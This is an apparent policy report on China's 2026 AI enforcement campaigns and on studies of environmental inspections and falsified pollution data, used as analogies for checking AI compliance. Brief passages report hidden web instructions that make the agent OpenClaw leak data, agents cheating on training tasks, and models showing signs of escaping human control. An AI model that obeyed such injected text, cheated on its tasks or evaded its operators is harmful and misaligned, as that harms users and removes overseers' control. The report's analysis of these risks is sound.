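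The campaign had two phases. According to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), the first targeted problems at the source: models without a filing, weak security review, unsafe training data, data poisoning and missing labels. The second targeted misuse of AI, including fake news, violent or vulgar material, impersonation, content harmful to children and automated accounts that pose as real people. The CAC published results after each phase, and in November it reported on another drive, aimed only at the impersonation of public figures.

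| Date of CAC report | What it covers | Websites, apps and other AI products dealt with | Items removed | Accounts dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2026 | First phase | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| 2 September 2026 | Second phase | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |
| 6 November 2026 | Drive against impersonation | Not given | Over 47,000 | 3,961 |

The September figures must refer to the second phase alone, since the first had already passed 5.61 million items. If the CAC counted nothing twice, the whole campaign removed about 11.6 million items and dealt with about 75,000 accounts and 16,400 products. In the July notice, which Xinhua carried, the CAC also reported taking down more than 1,300 AI goods for sale and nine open-source datasets. The Chinese word for what happened to the 14,000 products, *chuzhi*, means "dealt with" or "handled", so some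 may have disappeared from app stores, while others may only have received an order to fix a problem.

Provincial offices carried out much of the enforcement and had considerable freedom in how they did it. Beijing combined self-checks by platforms with regular patrols and technical screening. Jiangsu opened a special channel for public complaints, and Guangdong used on-site supervision and summoned companies for talks. Private companies also helped enforce the rules. Huawei's app store, for example, began checking whether generative AI apps had a filing and used labels. This makes sense because a few app stores can reach thousands of small developers far more easily than inspectors can. It would do little to constrain the handful of companies that train frontier models, because they can run models on their own machines without an app store.

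### What the counts leave out

It is hard to tell from these numbers whether companies obey the rules. The CAC did not estimate how much unlawful content existed before the campaign or how much remained afterwards, so the 5.61 million items could be nearly all of it or a small fraction. One person can also run many accounts, so the number of accounts may exceed the number of violators.

Comparing years does not solve the problem. In the first phase of its 2025 campaign, the CAC reported dealing with about 3,500 AI products, a quarter of the 2026 figure. It may have searched harder in 2026, violations may have spread, or there may have been more AI products to check. The 2025 campaign also targeted unfiled services and missing labels, so these problems persisted after at least one earlier crackdown, but the CAC did not publish how many of the offenders were repeat offenders.

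Impersonation had been one of the targets of the second phase, yet within about two months of its end the CAC was removing tens of thousands of items of the same kind in its November drive. Its notice, carried by Xinhua, described accounts that copied celebrities' faces and voices to sell goods, and others that spread false rumours that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. Offenders often return when a campaign of this kind ends. But new offenders may have replaced those the CAC had caught, and there might have been many more of them without the summer campaign.

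The published cases also contain very little information about penalties. In its September notice, carried by Xinhua, the CAC masked the names of the offending accounts and apps with asterisks. It said that operators of AI products who refused to correct a problem would face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure, but did not specify the size of the fines. If a company is penalized only after ignoring an order, its expected penalty for a first offence is close to zero, and its best strategy is to wait for a complaint. Waiting does limited damage when the violation is a missing label, because the company can add one within days, but an order to correct a forbidden training run may come too late.

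None of the three notices reports a test of a dangerous capability, such as whether a model could help an amateur grow a pathogen or break into a power company's network. The closest is a remark that MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had been detecting and blocking attempts to use AI to write computer viruses and phishing software. The CAC cited this as an example of good conduct and published no result that anyone could check.

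### ByteDance and the other large developers

The clearest penalty against a large AI company came on 28 April, two days before the campaign, when the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI-generated content properly: the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel", according to Jiang (2026), *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details.

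ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, so the case shows that size does not protect a company from public criticism. It is less clear that the penalty hurt, because a foreign observer cannot tell whether a manager lost a month's bonus or a career, or whether the company lost any money. It is also unclear why the CAC chose ByteDance. The company may have labelled less than its rivals did, or its apps may just have been the most prominent ones before a campaign.

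The CAC treated the biggest chatbots more mildly. It pressed ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to check their own chatbots (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, respectively) for content harmful to minors (Yangcheng Pai, *Cyberspace office urges Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and other models to rectify*, 2026). Self-checks can work when a company expects a serious inspection afterwards, but the CAC did not publish what the companies found.

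The CAC can be much harsher. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for data violations, a year after Didi had listed its shares in New York despite official misgivings. So weak penalties for AI labelling probably reflect a choice, not an inability to punish large companies. Other governments can take some reassurance from Beijing's ability to make a frontier developer regret breaking a training limit, but Beijing would use that ability only if it wanted to at the time.

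A company would have trouble challenging enforcement it thought unfair. A summons for talks is not among the penalties listed in China's Administrative Penalty Law, so it is hard to contest in court. A company could more easily contest a formal warning or a fine, but it would have to sue a regulator whose approval it needs for its next product.

### Severe risks

Chinese officials and state bodies have written extensively about catastrophic risks from AI, mostly in non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 publishes under the CAC's guidance. The first version came out in 2024, and version 3.0 followed in September 2026. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), by two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and abuse of open-source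 models. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC had stopped rushing out binding rules after its first ones on generative AI and was using the yearly framework to keep its influence.

Companies read a framework of this kind for hints about future rules, and engineers turn parts of it into standards. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It identifies 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, though the report also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to interrupt it. But a company that ignores a framework or a report has not broken a rule, so the CAC has nothing to enforce.

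Chinese agencies can react quickly without binding rules. After the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned in March that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. About a week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the manual drew more than a million views on one social network. The guidance was good public communication about a real security problem, but it left every decision to users.

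Testing for severe risks is also largely voluntary. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July on a state-led benchmark for large models that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Both could later include tests for help with weapons or for evading human control. Beijing already makes companies test their chatbots' political answers, so requiring such tests before release would be a fairly easy way to show other governments that it takes these dangers seriously.

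### What companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work, and study the risks of frontier systems. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading Chinese and American developers. The promises resemble the Seoul commitments of May 2024, but the Seoul signatories also promised to define which risks would be severe enough to stop them from releasing a model.

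Some signatories have since taken steps in this direction. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered Zhipu's decision to release its GLM-5.3 model in stages and DeepSeek's methods to stop agents from cheating on their training tasks. It also reported a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyberattacks in Kimi, the Beijing company Moonshot's model. The staged release is the most interesting of these steps because it puts the company at a disadvantage, as customers have to wait and rivals can catch up.

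It is difficult to say how much the pledges influenced any of this. Companies also want to avoid embarrassing failures, and business customers do not want an agent that cheats. The pledges set no deadlines and included no way to check compliance. The alliance could drop a company that broke its pledge, but this would have little effect on a company with a strong model.

Concordia AI's own tests are less encouraging. Its monitoring platform covers frontier models in general, not only those of the signatories. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A company can keep its promise to have a safety team while the dangers of its models grow faster than the team can handle.

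### What the leadership wants

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for everything from faulty brakes to political dissent. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, warns against assuming Beijing and Western researchers mean the same thing by AI safety. It argues that the Party's political goals remain central, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The enforcement record partly supports this view. The questions a chatbot must answer acceptably before approval begin with politics, and the CAC has put most of its visible effort into regulating content.

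But much of this content has little to do with dissent. A ban on virtual girlfriends for children, or a campaign against fake celebrities selling goods to pensioners, is ordinary consumer protection. Senior officials have also talked about severe risks for some time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that one of China's seven top leaders had warned at Davos in January 2025 against unrestrained competition in AI. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping had called for managing AI's risks and that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, had called for strengthening its security. According to Concordia AI, the CAC itself drew attention in September 2026 to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology.

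The CAC's warning and version 3.0 of the framework both appeared in the weeks before Xi met Trump in Washington, when China had reason to look like a responsible partner. Diplomacy is a less likely motive for an essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, whose main readers are Party officials. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

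The essay probably reflects real concern, since editors at *Qiushi* do not print such claims casually, and an official who raises the subject at work can now cite it. But that concern may not outweigh others. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a "powerful but governable technology". Someone with that view may support safety research and still see no need to slow a Chinese developer down.

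Political control and concern about severe risks also need not conflict. A ruling party that fears losing power has good reason to fear an AI system that nobody can control, and it might enforce a rule against such systems more strictly than a rule against unlabelled videos. The two aims diverge over sharing information. If a Chinese model tried to escape its operators during a test, the Party might well act firmly and treat the episode as a state secret. Foreign governments would then be unable to tell whether Beijing had solved such a problem or had never looked for one.

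## Statistical studies of environmental inspection campaigns

The CAC's counts show how much its campaigns removed, but not how companies behaved before the inspectors came or after they left. China's campaigns against pollution are better documented because public monitoring stations measure the air every hour, whether or not inspectors are present. In a central inspection, a team from the capital visits an area and bypasses local officials. Researchers have used the stations' readings to estimate how much polluters cut emissions during these inspections and how soon emissions rise again.

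### What the inspectors do

Chinese city governments had good reasons to go easy on polluting factories, which paid taxes and employed people. The cities also controlled the budgets of the environmental bureaus responsible for policing those factories. In July 2015, a Party group on reform approved a plan to send inspectors from Beijing. The first team went to Hebei, the province surrounding Beijing, at the start of 2016 as a trial. Four larger batches of inspections followed between July 2016 and September 2017, by which time teams had visited all 31 provinces.

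According to *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a serving or recently retired official with the rank of minister or provincial leader heads each inspection team, so a governor cannot dismiss the team as junior staff. The team usually stays for a month, during which it reads files, questions officials, visits factories unannounced and opens a hotline for residents' complaints. City officials have to investigate the complaints while the team watches. Afterwards the team gives the province a list of failings, and the province has 30 working days to send the State Council a plan for correcting them.

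According to official figures, the first round of inspections led to punishments for about 29,000 companies and fines totaling 1.43 billion yuan ($224 million). The average was less than $8,000 per company, a small sum for a steelworks. The teams put more pressure on officials. They questioned 18,448, and the authorities held 18,199 accountable, which can mean anything from a warning to dismissal. Police detained 1,527 people.

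*Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) describes how this pressure affected Laoganma, a famous chilli sauce maker and major taxpayer in the city of Guiyang. To attract its factory, the local government had taken over and paid for the company's pollution control, and had signed a contract restricting environmental enforcement there. Residents complained about greasy fumes for years. When a central team arrived in April 2017, it received 19 complaints about Laoganma in three days. The team summoned the company four times that year, and city and provincial officials began to press it too. The company reportedly changed its technology and moved its factory. A city that shields a prized AI laboratory from enforcement might also stop doing so if a team of this rank arrived.

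The inspections have since become routine, with a second round from 2019 to 2022 and a third that began in November 2023. They now also have a basis in statute, because the Environmental Code, in force since 15 August 2026, contains provisions on them, according to Xinhua's *China deploys five teams for latest batch of environmental inspections* (2026). Xinhua reported that by August 2026 teams had covered every province three times and assigned 6,475 correction tasks, and that in May and June they spent a month in seven provinces and passed 20,154 complaints to local authorities, who had fully or partly resolved 12,059 by the time the teams left. But Beijing still decides where to send a team and what it looks for. In October 2026, for example, it sent three teams to look for pollution in caves, sinkholes and valleys.

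### Comparing early and late provinces

The first round can be studied statistically because the teams arrived in different provinces at different times. Difference-in-differences compares the change in places where a policy has begun with the change over the same period in places where it has not. Suppose sulphur dioxide falls by 12 units in Henan while inspectors are there, and by 4 units over the same weeks in Hubei, which is inspected in the next batch. The estimated effect of the inspection would be 8 units, assuming that Henan would have had the other 4 anyway, perhaps because of the weather.

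The method gives a wrong answer if Beijing chose provinces where pollution was about to change for some other reason. Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, think this is unlikely because every province got a visit, officials mixed regions within each batch, and they generally gave provinces only a few days' notice. Still, before the visits, sulphur dioxide levels were about 25 micrograms per cubic metre higher around plants in one batch than around other plants, and about 25 micrograms lower in the next batch. Karplus and Wu therefore gave more weight to uninspected plants that resembled the inspected ones in location, age, ownership and earlier pollution.

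### A month of cleaner air

Karplus and Wu studied 973 coal-fired power plants in six provinces from May 2014 to May 2018. For each plant they took the hourly sulphur dioxide readings from the nearest public monitoring station and averaged them by week. While inspectors were in the province, sulphur dioxide near the plants was 25 to 27 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. (These are log points, a unit economists often use for changes. In ordinary percentages the drop was 22 to 24 per cent.)

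Sulphur dioxide then gradually rose again. It was still about 16 per cent below its earlier level over the first 12 weeks after the team left, and about 9 per cent below over the next 12. After 24 weeks, no measurable improvement remained. In a simpler comparison of cities across the whole country, inspected and uninspected cities looked alike again after about eight weeks.

The plants could clean up and relapse easily because about 80 per cent of them already had scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from smoke. By one estimate, running a scrubber costs about a quarter of a generator's profit margin, so a manager who thinks nobody is checking can save money by switching it off. Plants could also have cut pollution by generating less electricity, but nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with output, dropped by only 3 to 7 per cent. Karplus and Wu conclude that plants must have been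 running scrubbers they normally left idle. For nearly six months after the visit, nitrogen oxides were 3 to 6 per cent above their earlier level, which suggests that the plants were making up for lost production.

An AI company could similarly pause a forbidden training run when inspectors arrive and resume it from the last saved copy of the model after they leave.

The environment ministry regularly received monitoring data throughout this period, so Beijing could have seen that pollution had returned. Karplus and Wu suggest that the central government may have wanted lasting improvement but hesitated to keep overriding local governments. It may also have used the inspections mainly to find the worst problems, or to show the public that it was acting and that local officials were to blame. On any of these explanations, more monitoring would not have been enough to keep the scrubbers running.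 Similarly, a foreign government's help in detecting forbidden training runs would not be enough to stop them if Beijing did not want to act on what it learned.

### Plants that outrank the city

State-owned plants that answered to the central or provincial government cut pollution as much as other plants during the inspection, but their pollution rose again sooner. In the first 12 weeks after the inspection, their sulphur dioxide rebounded by about 6.5 percentage points more than that of other plants, and then the difference disappeared.

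Karplus and Wu attribute this to rank. Once the inspection team leaves, the city's environmental bureau is in charge again, and it has little power over a manager whose superiors outrank the mayor. Officials in Hunan were reportedly afraid to tackle violations by centrally owned companies. Managers of centrally owned plants could therefore be fairly sure that nothing would happen to them, while managers of city-owned plants had to wait and see whether the city had become stricter.

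The explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is not strong. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in fourteen. The high-ranking group also combines centrally and provincially owned plants, so the result does not show that the centrally owned ones were worst. Karplus and Wu found that among plants with scrubbers, private plants relapsed too, about two thirds as strongly as the high-ranking state plants. City-owned plants showed no clear relapse linked to having a scrubber.

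This matters for AI because Chinese developers also differ in whom they answer to. China Telecom, which the central government owns, trains its own large models, and a city office would have as much trouble policing it as policing a centrally owned power plant. Most of the leading developers are private, but private companies can have political connections. DeepSeek's founder attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025, and a Hangzhou official seems very unlikely to shut down the company's servers on their own initiative after that. If a city or provincial office is responsible for enforcing a training limit between visits by central inspectors, enforcement will probably be weakest at the companies other countries worry about most.

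The obvious remedy is for Beijing to supervise those companies itself. In 2019 the inspectors began to do this with two large centrally owned companies, China Minmetals and China National Chemical. *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections* (Wu, 2023) studied the return visits that followed the first round and found that direct central attention to high-ranking plants may have prolonged the effect.

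### Evidence of lasting gains

Other researchers found improvements that may have outlasted the visits. Pan and Hong (2022), in *Benefits and costs of campaign-style environmental implementation*, used yearly data on 500 cities from 2009 to 2018 and estimated that the inspections cut water pollution by 20.7 per cent on average. If every factory had stopped polluting for one month and then gone back to normal, the yearly total would have fallen by only about 8 per cent, so either the gains lasted well beyond the visit or the estimate includes the effect of something else. Beijing was also tightening water policy in other ways in these years, for instance by making named officials, known as river chiefs, responsible for particular rivers.

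The effect of inspections on air quality varied by pollutant. Feng and colleagues used daily readings from 285 cities between 2013 and 2019. In the first month after the inspectors left, no pollutant fell significantly and several rose. From the second month to the twelfth, sulphur dioxide and PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across, such as dust) were lower than predicted without an inspection. Finer particles fell in some months but not in others, carbon monoxide did not change, and nitrogen dioxide and ozone mostly rose. Feng and colleagues think local governments concentrated on the pollution residents complain about, since people can see dust and smell sulphur dioxide. But *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reported significant falls in PM10, finer particles and carbon monoxide, and no significant fall in sulphur dioxide.

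Shen and colleagues asked whether powerful companies still got away with more violations. They combined confidential ministry data on companies in six heavily polluting industries with readings from monitors inside the companies' smokestacks, and counted how often each company broke an emission standard. From 2014 to 2016, each extra percentage point in a company's share of its city's industrial output was associated with about 7 per cent more violations. (The working paper prints 0.07 per cent, but its coefficient implies the larger figure.) The link disappeared in 2017 and 2018. In the published version, Shen and colleagues (2025) add that influential companies had also received fewer penalties before the inspections. They conclude that a campaign can become an institution if the government repeats it often enough for companies to expect the next visit.

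Some effects of the inspections are hard to reverse. Dong, Huang and Li (2025), in *Campaign-style enforcement and corporate environmental governance*, found that heavily polluting listed companies invested more in pollution control after inspections, though less so where business and local government had close ties. New equipment is encouraging, but companies also have to use it, as the idle scrubbers show. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Governmental inspection and local legislation on environmental protection*, found that inspections led local legislatures to pass more and better environmental laws, especially where existing law was weak.

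### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it measured | Data | After the inspectors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karplus and Wu | Sulphur dioxide near 973 coal plants | Weekly, 2014–2018 | Back to the earlier level after 24 weeks |
| Feng and colleagues | Six air pollutants in 285 cities | Daily, 2013–2019 | Sulphur dioxide and PM10 lower from the second month to the twelfth |
| Pan and Hong | Water pollution in 500 cities | Yearly, 2009–2018 | Average fall of 20.7 per cent |
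| Shen and colleagues | Violations by industrial companies | Yearly, 2014–2018 | Influential companies no longer worse than others |

The choice of pollutant explains some of the disagreement, but studies of sulphur dioxide also reached different results. Location may be part of the reason. Karplus and Wu looked at the air around power plants, where managers can turn scrubbers off again after an inspection. Feng and colleagues looked at whole cities, where sulphur dioxide also comes from small boilers and household stoves. Many cities removed these boilers and stoves in the same years, so their emissions would not have returned after the inspections.

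The longer a study follows the cities, the harder it is to isolate the effect of the inspections. After September 2017 every province had been inspected, so estimates for later months have to compare provinces inspected early with those inspected late. Sulphur dioxide was also falling across the country as power plants adapted to stricter emission standards. Karplus and Wu attribute the long-term decline to those standards and none of it to the inspections. If a method did not fully separate the two, a lasting improvement produced by the standards would appear to come from the inspections. Karplus and Wu's result on sulphur dioxide therefore seems more reliable than that of Feng and colleagues, though it covers fewer places.

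The source of the data also matters. Public air stations are fairly hard for a power plant to influence, but some companies have falsified readings from their own smokestacks. Readings from river stations can overstate improvements in the river as a whole. He, Wang and Zhang found that officials enforced the rules more strictly on factories just upstream of a station than on those just downstream, whose pollution the station does not detect.

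Shen and colleagues also answer a different question from Karplus and Wu, because the gap between powerful and ordinary companies can close even while both relapse. They compared the years before and after the inspections instead of using difference-in-differences, because they wanted to compare companies within the same province and inspectors visited whole provinces at once. Any other national change around 2017 might therefore have narrowed the gap. They describe 2018 as a year between waves of inspections, but inspectors returned to twenty provinces that year.

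The most important difference may be what companies expected. Beijing announced only in December 2017 that it would repeat the inspections every few years. By then, the 36 weeks that Karplus and Wu followed had ended for plants in the Hebei trial and the next two batches, so those plants had good reason to treat the visit as a one-off. The companies in the 2018 data knew that inspectors would return, so they had more reason to expect a penalty if they relapsed.

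But Wu's study of the return visits suggests that repetition alone is unreliable. Overall, the visits had less effect the second time, as plants learned how seriously to take them. Companies respond both to whether they think inspectors will return and to what they expect inspectors to do then. After the AI clean-ups of 2025 and 2026, Chinese AI companies can reasonably expect another, but they can also expect a light penalty if they correct problems when told to.

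### Closing first and asking later

Closing factories also keeps pollution down. To satisfy inspectors, some local governments closed whole groups of plants, including ones that obeyed the rules. Some also shut small restaurants and removed household stoves. The political scientist Denise van der Kamp, in *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023), calls this blunt force regulation and argues that it helps Beijing control its officials. Inspectors can confirm that a city has closed every brickworks by visiting the sites, whereas checking that it applies an emission standard fairly requires reliable measurements from every factory and some way of spotting favours. The losses fall partly on owners who had paid for cleaner equipment and were shut down anyway.

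China's central government officially opposes closing plants just to satisfy inspectors. The environment ministry issued guidance against it in 2018. According to Xinhua, the office that runs the inspections wrote in October 2026 to the ministries and provinces it would inspect next, forbidding emergency shutdowns, "campaign-style" corrections, and closing plants first and discussing it later. The office was still sending such letters after ten years of inspections, so many local officials presumably still consider a closure the safest way to satisfy a team that will leave in a month.

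Researchers disagree about the economic cost. Pan and Hong valued the health benefits of cleaner water at $12.26 billion or more and found no additional economic costs. Their finding on costs is hard to reconcile with the closures and with He and colleagues' estimate that cutting pollution by 10 per cent lowered productivity in China's polluting industries by 3 per cent.

A regulator that could not tell which AI models were dangerous might similarly halt every training run above a certain size. Other governments might prefer this, because they could recognise an idle data centre more easily than a careful safety review. But a general halt would stop much harmless work, and the greater the economic loss, the sooner Beijing would want to end it.

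### Activity that no station records

All of these methods need measurements from before, during and after the inspection, and from places the inspectors did not visit. AI training leaves no public trace that can be measured in this way. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its cooling equipment, and the power company knows how much electricity it uses, but neither source can easily show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A researcher studying a campaign of AI inspections would have to rely mostly on the inspectors' records, which stop when the inspectors leave.

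There are also too few AI developers for this kind of statistical study. Karplus and Wu studied 973 plants and were still unsure whether high-ranking plants behaved differently. China has perhaps a dozen companies near the frontier, most of them in a handful of cities. An average would not be very informative anyway, because a single forbidden training run could cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

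Comparisons between provinces can also miss some of the benefits of inspections. If companies everywhere become more careful when they hear that Beijing is sending inspectors, inspected and uninspected provinces improve together and the comparison shows no effect. Karplus and Wu saw signs that some cities cleaned up before their own inspections began. An AI inspection campaign might likewise deter companies that no inspector ever visited, and nobody would be able to measure this effect.

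Even a large and visible violation can continue for years between central inspections. In June 2025 China Daily reported that central inspectors in Dezhou, a city in Shandong, had found that the company Jinguan had two unapproved electric furnaces and had illegally produced 670,000 tons of steel since 2022. A city government can hardly overlook a steelworks of that size, so local officials probably knew about it. They could much more easily miss a training run in a data centre that already had permission to operate.

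## Independent measurements and field experiments on local compliance

The air-quality readings behind the research on central inspections are fairly trustworthy because Beijing had recently taken control of them from local officials. Before automatic monitoring was introduced between 2012 and 2014, city environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the ministry, which did not validate them, and the readings affected the careers of the city's leaders. Several research groups have compared official figures with a second source that local officials could not alter, usually a satellite. Others have run randomised experiments to find out what makes officials, companies and auditors more honest. A foreign government that relied on a Chinese AI rule would depend on reports from people in much the same position as these officials, companies and auditors.

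### Too many blue skies

For years China judged a city's air by its number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index was 100 or lower. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, from 2003 a city needed at least 80 per cent blue-sky days to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 at least 85 per cent. A day just over 100 therefore counted against the city's leaders. In Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*, the American consultant Steven Andrews pointed out that Chengdu reported 52 days just under the cut-off in 2007 and none just over it.

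Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, used daily data from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010 to look for a sudden drop in the number of days with pollution just above the cut-off for a blue-sky day. Such a drop is suspicious because cities can't control their pollution precisely. Closing factories may turn many bad days into blue-sky days, but the weather will still spread the readings smoothly across the cut-off. Ghanem and Zhang used confidential data on each pollutant instead of the published index because the index's formula can produce a break even when everyone reports honestly.

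For PM10, 61 cities (55 per cent of those tested) had a statistically significant break. Chance alone would have produced five or six. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom caused a city to miss a blue-sky day, showed no such pattern. Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities and found that suspicious reports were more likely on clear, windless days, when a false reading is hardest to notice. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) later estimated, in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, that between 4 and 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were false, a total of about 208 days over the decade.

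Ghanem and Zhang had no independent measure of pollution for most of these cities, so they call their evidence suggestive. Their test also detects cheating only at the cut-off, so it would miss a bureau that subtracted the same amount from every reading. Some officials may not have needed to invent readings, because a daily PM10 average required only 12 hours of data, and a bureau could blame faulty equipment and discard the dirtiest hours.

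### When the stations began to report for themselves

Between 2012 and 2014, the central government connected the stations to a network that sends their readings to Beijing and the public in real time. The equipment that measures PM10 stayed the same, so if cities had been reporting honestly, their figures should not have changed on the day they joined. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a regression discontinuity design, comparing readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after they joined, when little else should have differed.

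Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after automation, and it stayed higher for at least a year. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from monitors at US consulates did not jump, which means that the reporting had changed rather than the air.

The rise in reported pollution varied widely between cities. Greenstone and colleagues had enough data to study 74 cities separately. In 33 of them reported pollution clearly rose, and in 12 the estimated rise was more than 75 micrograms. The others showed no clear sign of underreporting. The average rise across these cities was 29 micrograms, or 17 with more weight on the more precise estimates, so the typical rise may be smaller than the headline figure. Many cities joined the network on 1 January, when winter smog is near its worst. Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for the season, and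 the satellite data make it unlikely that winter explains the jump, although they had to average those data by month.

Poorer cities and cities with dirtier air hid more pollution. Ghanem and Zhang, however, had found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities. Both results can be true, because Ghanem and Zhang's statistic measures confidence that a break exists at the cut-off, not how much pollution a city hid. A rich city might have lowered its readings by a few points on borderline days, while a poor one cut every reading by a third. A foreign government that used only one of these tests to decide which local reports to believe could easily trust the wrong cities.

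Foreign measurements helped bring about the reform. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began to publish hourly readings of fine particles from its own monitor. These were usually higher than the official figures, which Chinese citizens began to doubt. In 2012 a deputy environment minister told foreign embassies to stop publishing such data, but that same year the government tightened its air-quality standard and started building the automatic network. The embassy's monitoring worked because anyone with a sensor can measure the air outside a building. But foreign governments can stop publishing for their own reasons, as the United States did with its embassies' air readings in March 2025, citing its budget.

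Automated monitoring makes reports harder to falsify, but officials can still tamper with the sensors. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the air samplers at monitoring stations to lower the readings, and a court later sent several of them to prison.

### Power plants under a satellite

Companies have also had reasons to underreport their emissions. In July 2014 existing coal plants in China had to meet stricter limits on sulphur dioxide. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of smoke to 200 in most places and 50 in "key regions", mainly the crowded areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. Monitors in the plants' smokestacks recorded the concentration every hour.

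*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the smokestack data with NASA satellite readings of the air within 35 kilometres of each plant. Because a satellite also picks up sulphur from neighbouring plants, the study used 35 plants that each had at least half of the coal-power capacity in their area.

| Area | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Fall reported by plants | Fall in satellite readings |
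|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted regions | 200 | 28% | 19% |
| Key regions | 50 | 40% | None |

(The percentages are converted from log points.)

In the less polluted regions, the satellite and smokestack readings agreed fairly well. The satellite should record a smaller fall, since some of the sulphur in the air comes from elsewhere. When Karplus and colleagues kept only the most isolated plants, the two falls were almost equal. In the key regions, plants reported a larger improvement, but the satellite detected none. Misreporting is the most likely explanation. Plant managers there were under more pressure, and the penalties for false data had been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Some plants stopped sending data for a few weeks and then reported much better compliance. But plants may also have shifted production to unmonitored boilers, in which case all their readings could have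 been true.

The result for the key regions is based on 190 of the 901 monthly observations, which suggests only seven or eight plants. The reported fall could plausibly be anything from 4 to 62 per cent. Many plants also reported breaking the new limit. In the key regions, the share of hours in which plants reported compliance fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 50 per cent after the deadline. Karplus and colleagues conclude that falsification was far from universal but may have increased as compliance became harder.

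Honest reporting was weakest where the rule was most demanding, as compliance is in Downs and colleagues' account of treaties. A good record of honest reporting under an easy AI rule would therefore be weak evidence that the same companies would report honestly under the harder rules of an ambitious agreement.

### Clean water beside the monitor

Officials can also improve a reading without falsifying it, by cleaning up only what the monitor detects, as they did upstream of river monitoring stations in China. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang) compares factories just upstream of 161 stations with factories just downstream, from 2000 to 2007. The government had chosen the sites mostly for the river's depth, width and speed, before the readings mattered politically, so the factories on either side should have been similar.

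Polluters upstream of the monitoring station discharged 52 to 57 per cent less organic pollution than those downstream. They used less water, ran for about 200 fewer hours a year and had more treatment equipment. They also paid higher discharge fees despite polluting less, so officials in the same area applied two standards. The stricter standard lowered upstream polluters' productivity by about a quarter, but only within a few kilometres of the station, because pollution from further away breaks up before it reaches the instruments.

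He and colleagues have good evidence that officials' ambition for promotion was the cause. The productivity gap appeared only after 2003, when the central government began to link water readings to promotion. The gap was large where the city's Party secretary was young enough to be promoted and insignificant where the secretary was close to 57, when promotion normally ends. He and colleagues found no effect on state-owned companies, though their sample contained few of them. The discharge figures came from a government survey that the largest polluters filled in themselves. These companies had little reason to lie, because the law forbids regulators to punish anyone on the basis of the survey.

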